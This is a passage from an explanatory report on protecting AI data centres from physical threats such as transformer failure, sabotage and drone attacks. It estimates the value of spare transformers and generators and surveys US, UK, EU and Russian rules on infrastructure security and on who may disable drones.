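$300 billion / (5 × 365 × 4.5) = $36.5 million per gigawatt-day

The estimated price is a little over twice the reference campus's depreciation of $16 million a day, which is plausible because a customer also pays for electricity, staff and profit. The true price is probably higher, because the sites open in stages.

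Suppose the campus has a 0.1% yearly chance of losing a transformer that feeds a quarter of the site. Without a spare it loses 224 gigawatt-days. With one, installation and testing might take 30 days, for a loss of 0.25 × 30 = 7.5. The spare therefore saves

0.001 × (224 − 7.5) = 0.22 gigawatt-days a year

which is worth about $7.9 million. If the spare costs $15 million and the owner spends 10% of that each year on capital and upkeep, the annual cost is $1.5 million. The spare is then worth buying if the yearly chance of failure is above 0.019%, or about once in 5,300 years. Apart from the price of computing and the transformer's lead time, these inputs are invented.

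Solar storms alone would not justify buying a spare transformer for the inland campus, where the central estimate for losing a transformer to a storm was 0.011% a year. To justify it, the risk of internal faults and sabotage has to be counted too, or several campuses have to share the spare.

Generators do worse on the same test. With two days of fuel, they would save the inland campus about 0.06 gigawatt-days a year, worth $2 million, but enough generators to carry the full load would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This helps explain why some of the largest AI sites don't have full backup.

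The calculation leaves out ruined chips, lost data and the harm to people who depend on the service. IAPS argues that companies underinvest in security because they don't bear all the losses a breach causes society. Its argument concerns cyberattacks, but it applies equally to physical attacks, such as one that leaves a hospital without a service it uses.

The calculation also leaves out attackers who move to another site when one campus improves its defences. A spare transformer mostly avoids this problem because it speeds up recovery without diverting attackers to other sites, and several owners can benefit from sharing one.

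### Who has to protect data centres

In the United States, owners protect their data centres with little direction from the federal government. Data centres are not a separate sector among the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to American Security Project, but fall under several of them, each with its own lead agency. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. Cloud providers that serve federal agencies must meet a physical security standard, but it doesn't cover most private infrastructure companies.

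The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with minimum physical security standards. It also calls for an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030, but the only source it cites for that figure is a commercial guide to data centre costs. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes another report that called for a designation in August, so the government had still not acted five months after the Gulf strikes.

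The UK announced in 2024 that it would designate data centres as critical national infrastructure. The European Union's NIS2 directive imposes security and resilience duties on data centre and cloud providers. It focuses on cybersecurity but also covers the physical surroundings of computer systems. Neither measure requires defences against air attack.

In October 2026 the UK offered faster grid connections to strategic data centres that pass five tests, one of them on security. The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) lists secure computing for public services, information-sharing with the government and stronger cyber standards under that test, but no physical defences.

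Russia has gone furthest. A decree signed in late August lets the government take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its operator fails to protect it, including from drones. After the October strikes, a task force at the digital ministry issued recommendations for planned, unfinished and existing data centres, whoever owns them. Kommersant reports that it sorts the critical ones into three classes:

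- K1: damage could disrupt key government functions for an hour or more
- K2: damage could disrupt important regional or industry systems for four hours or more
- K3: damage would cause serious losses to individual companies but not to the state as a whole

The Russian government recommends building new K1 sites underground or in bunkers, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*. For existing sites, it recommends making them harder to see from the air and adding protective structures to keep the server halls, cooling and power running. Experts quoted by CNews expect the work to take six months to a year and to raise prices by 5–10% on top of inflation. Although these are recommendations, the August decree gives operators a strong reason to follow them.

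### Who may stop a drone

US federal aviation and communications laws forbid private companies from interfering with drones, as CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped* explains. A data centre owner who detects a hostile drone therefore generally may not jam it or shoot it down, and has to call someone with the authority to act.

Until recently, the power to stop drones that threaten critical infrastructure belonged mostly to federal agencies. A law passed in December 2025 extended it to trained state and local police. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, officers can qualify online to detect drones and warn their pilots, but they need hands-on training at an FBI centre before they can disable a drone, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

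By July only 46 agencies had staff with that training, according to *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026). Crenshaw and Roberti wrote it for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants more training centres. With so few trained agencies, most data centres are unlikely to have a qualified local officer nearby. A drone travelling at 150 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres in two minutes, so even a qualified officer may arrive too late.

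Senator Tom Cotton's bill would let trained private guards disable drones at designated high-risk sites and provide $250 million over five years for equipment. The designated sites would include at least nuclear plants, key substations and grid control centres. Data centres would benefit directly only if the Department of Homeland Security added them to the list, though protecting a substation also helps the data centres it supplies.

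In May the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026), proposed letting operators of certain fixed sites request limits on drone flights overhead. Operators currently need a government agency to sponsor the request, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The proposal sets criteria for each of the 16 critical sectors, so a data centre would probably have to qualify under one of them. A restriction would not stop an attacker, but it would make any drone near the site suspicious, which matters because the US has more than a million registered drones.

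On 9 November the US government announced a joint process for evaluating and deploying counter-drone technology. The initiative coordinates work between federal agencies and gives data centre owners no new powers. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) notes that the initiative does not identify any new or imminent threat.

Some European governments are starting to give infrastructure companies powers once confined to the military, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). Some utilities want permission to shoot drones down themselves. Reuters found that counter-drone technology was developing faster than the rules on who may use it, and that the law was unclear about who can order a response.
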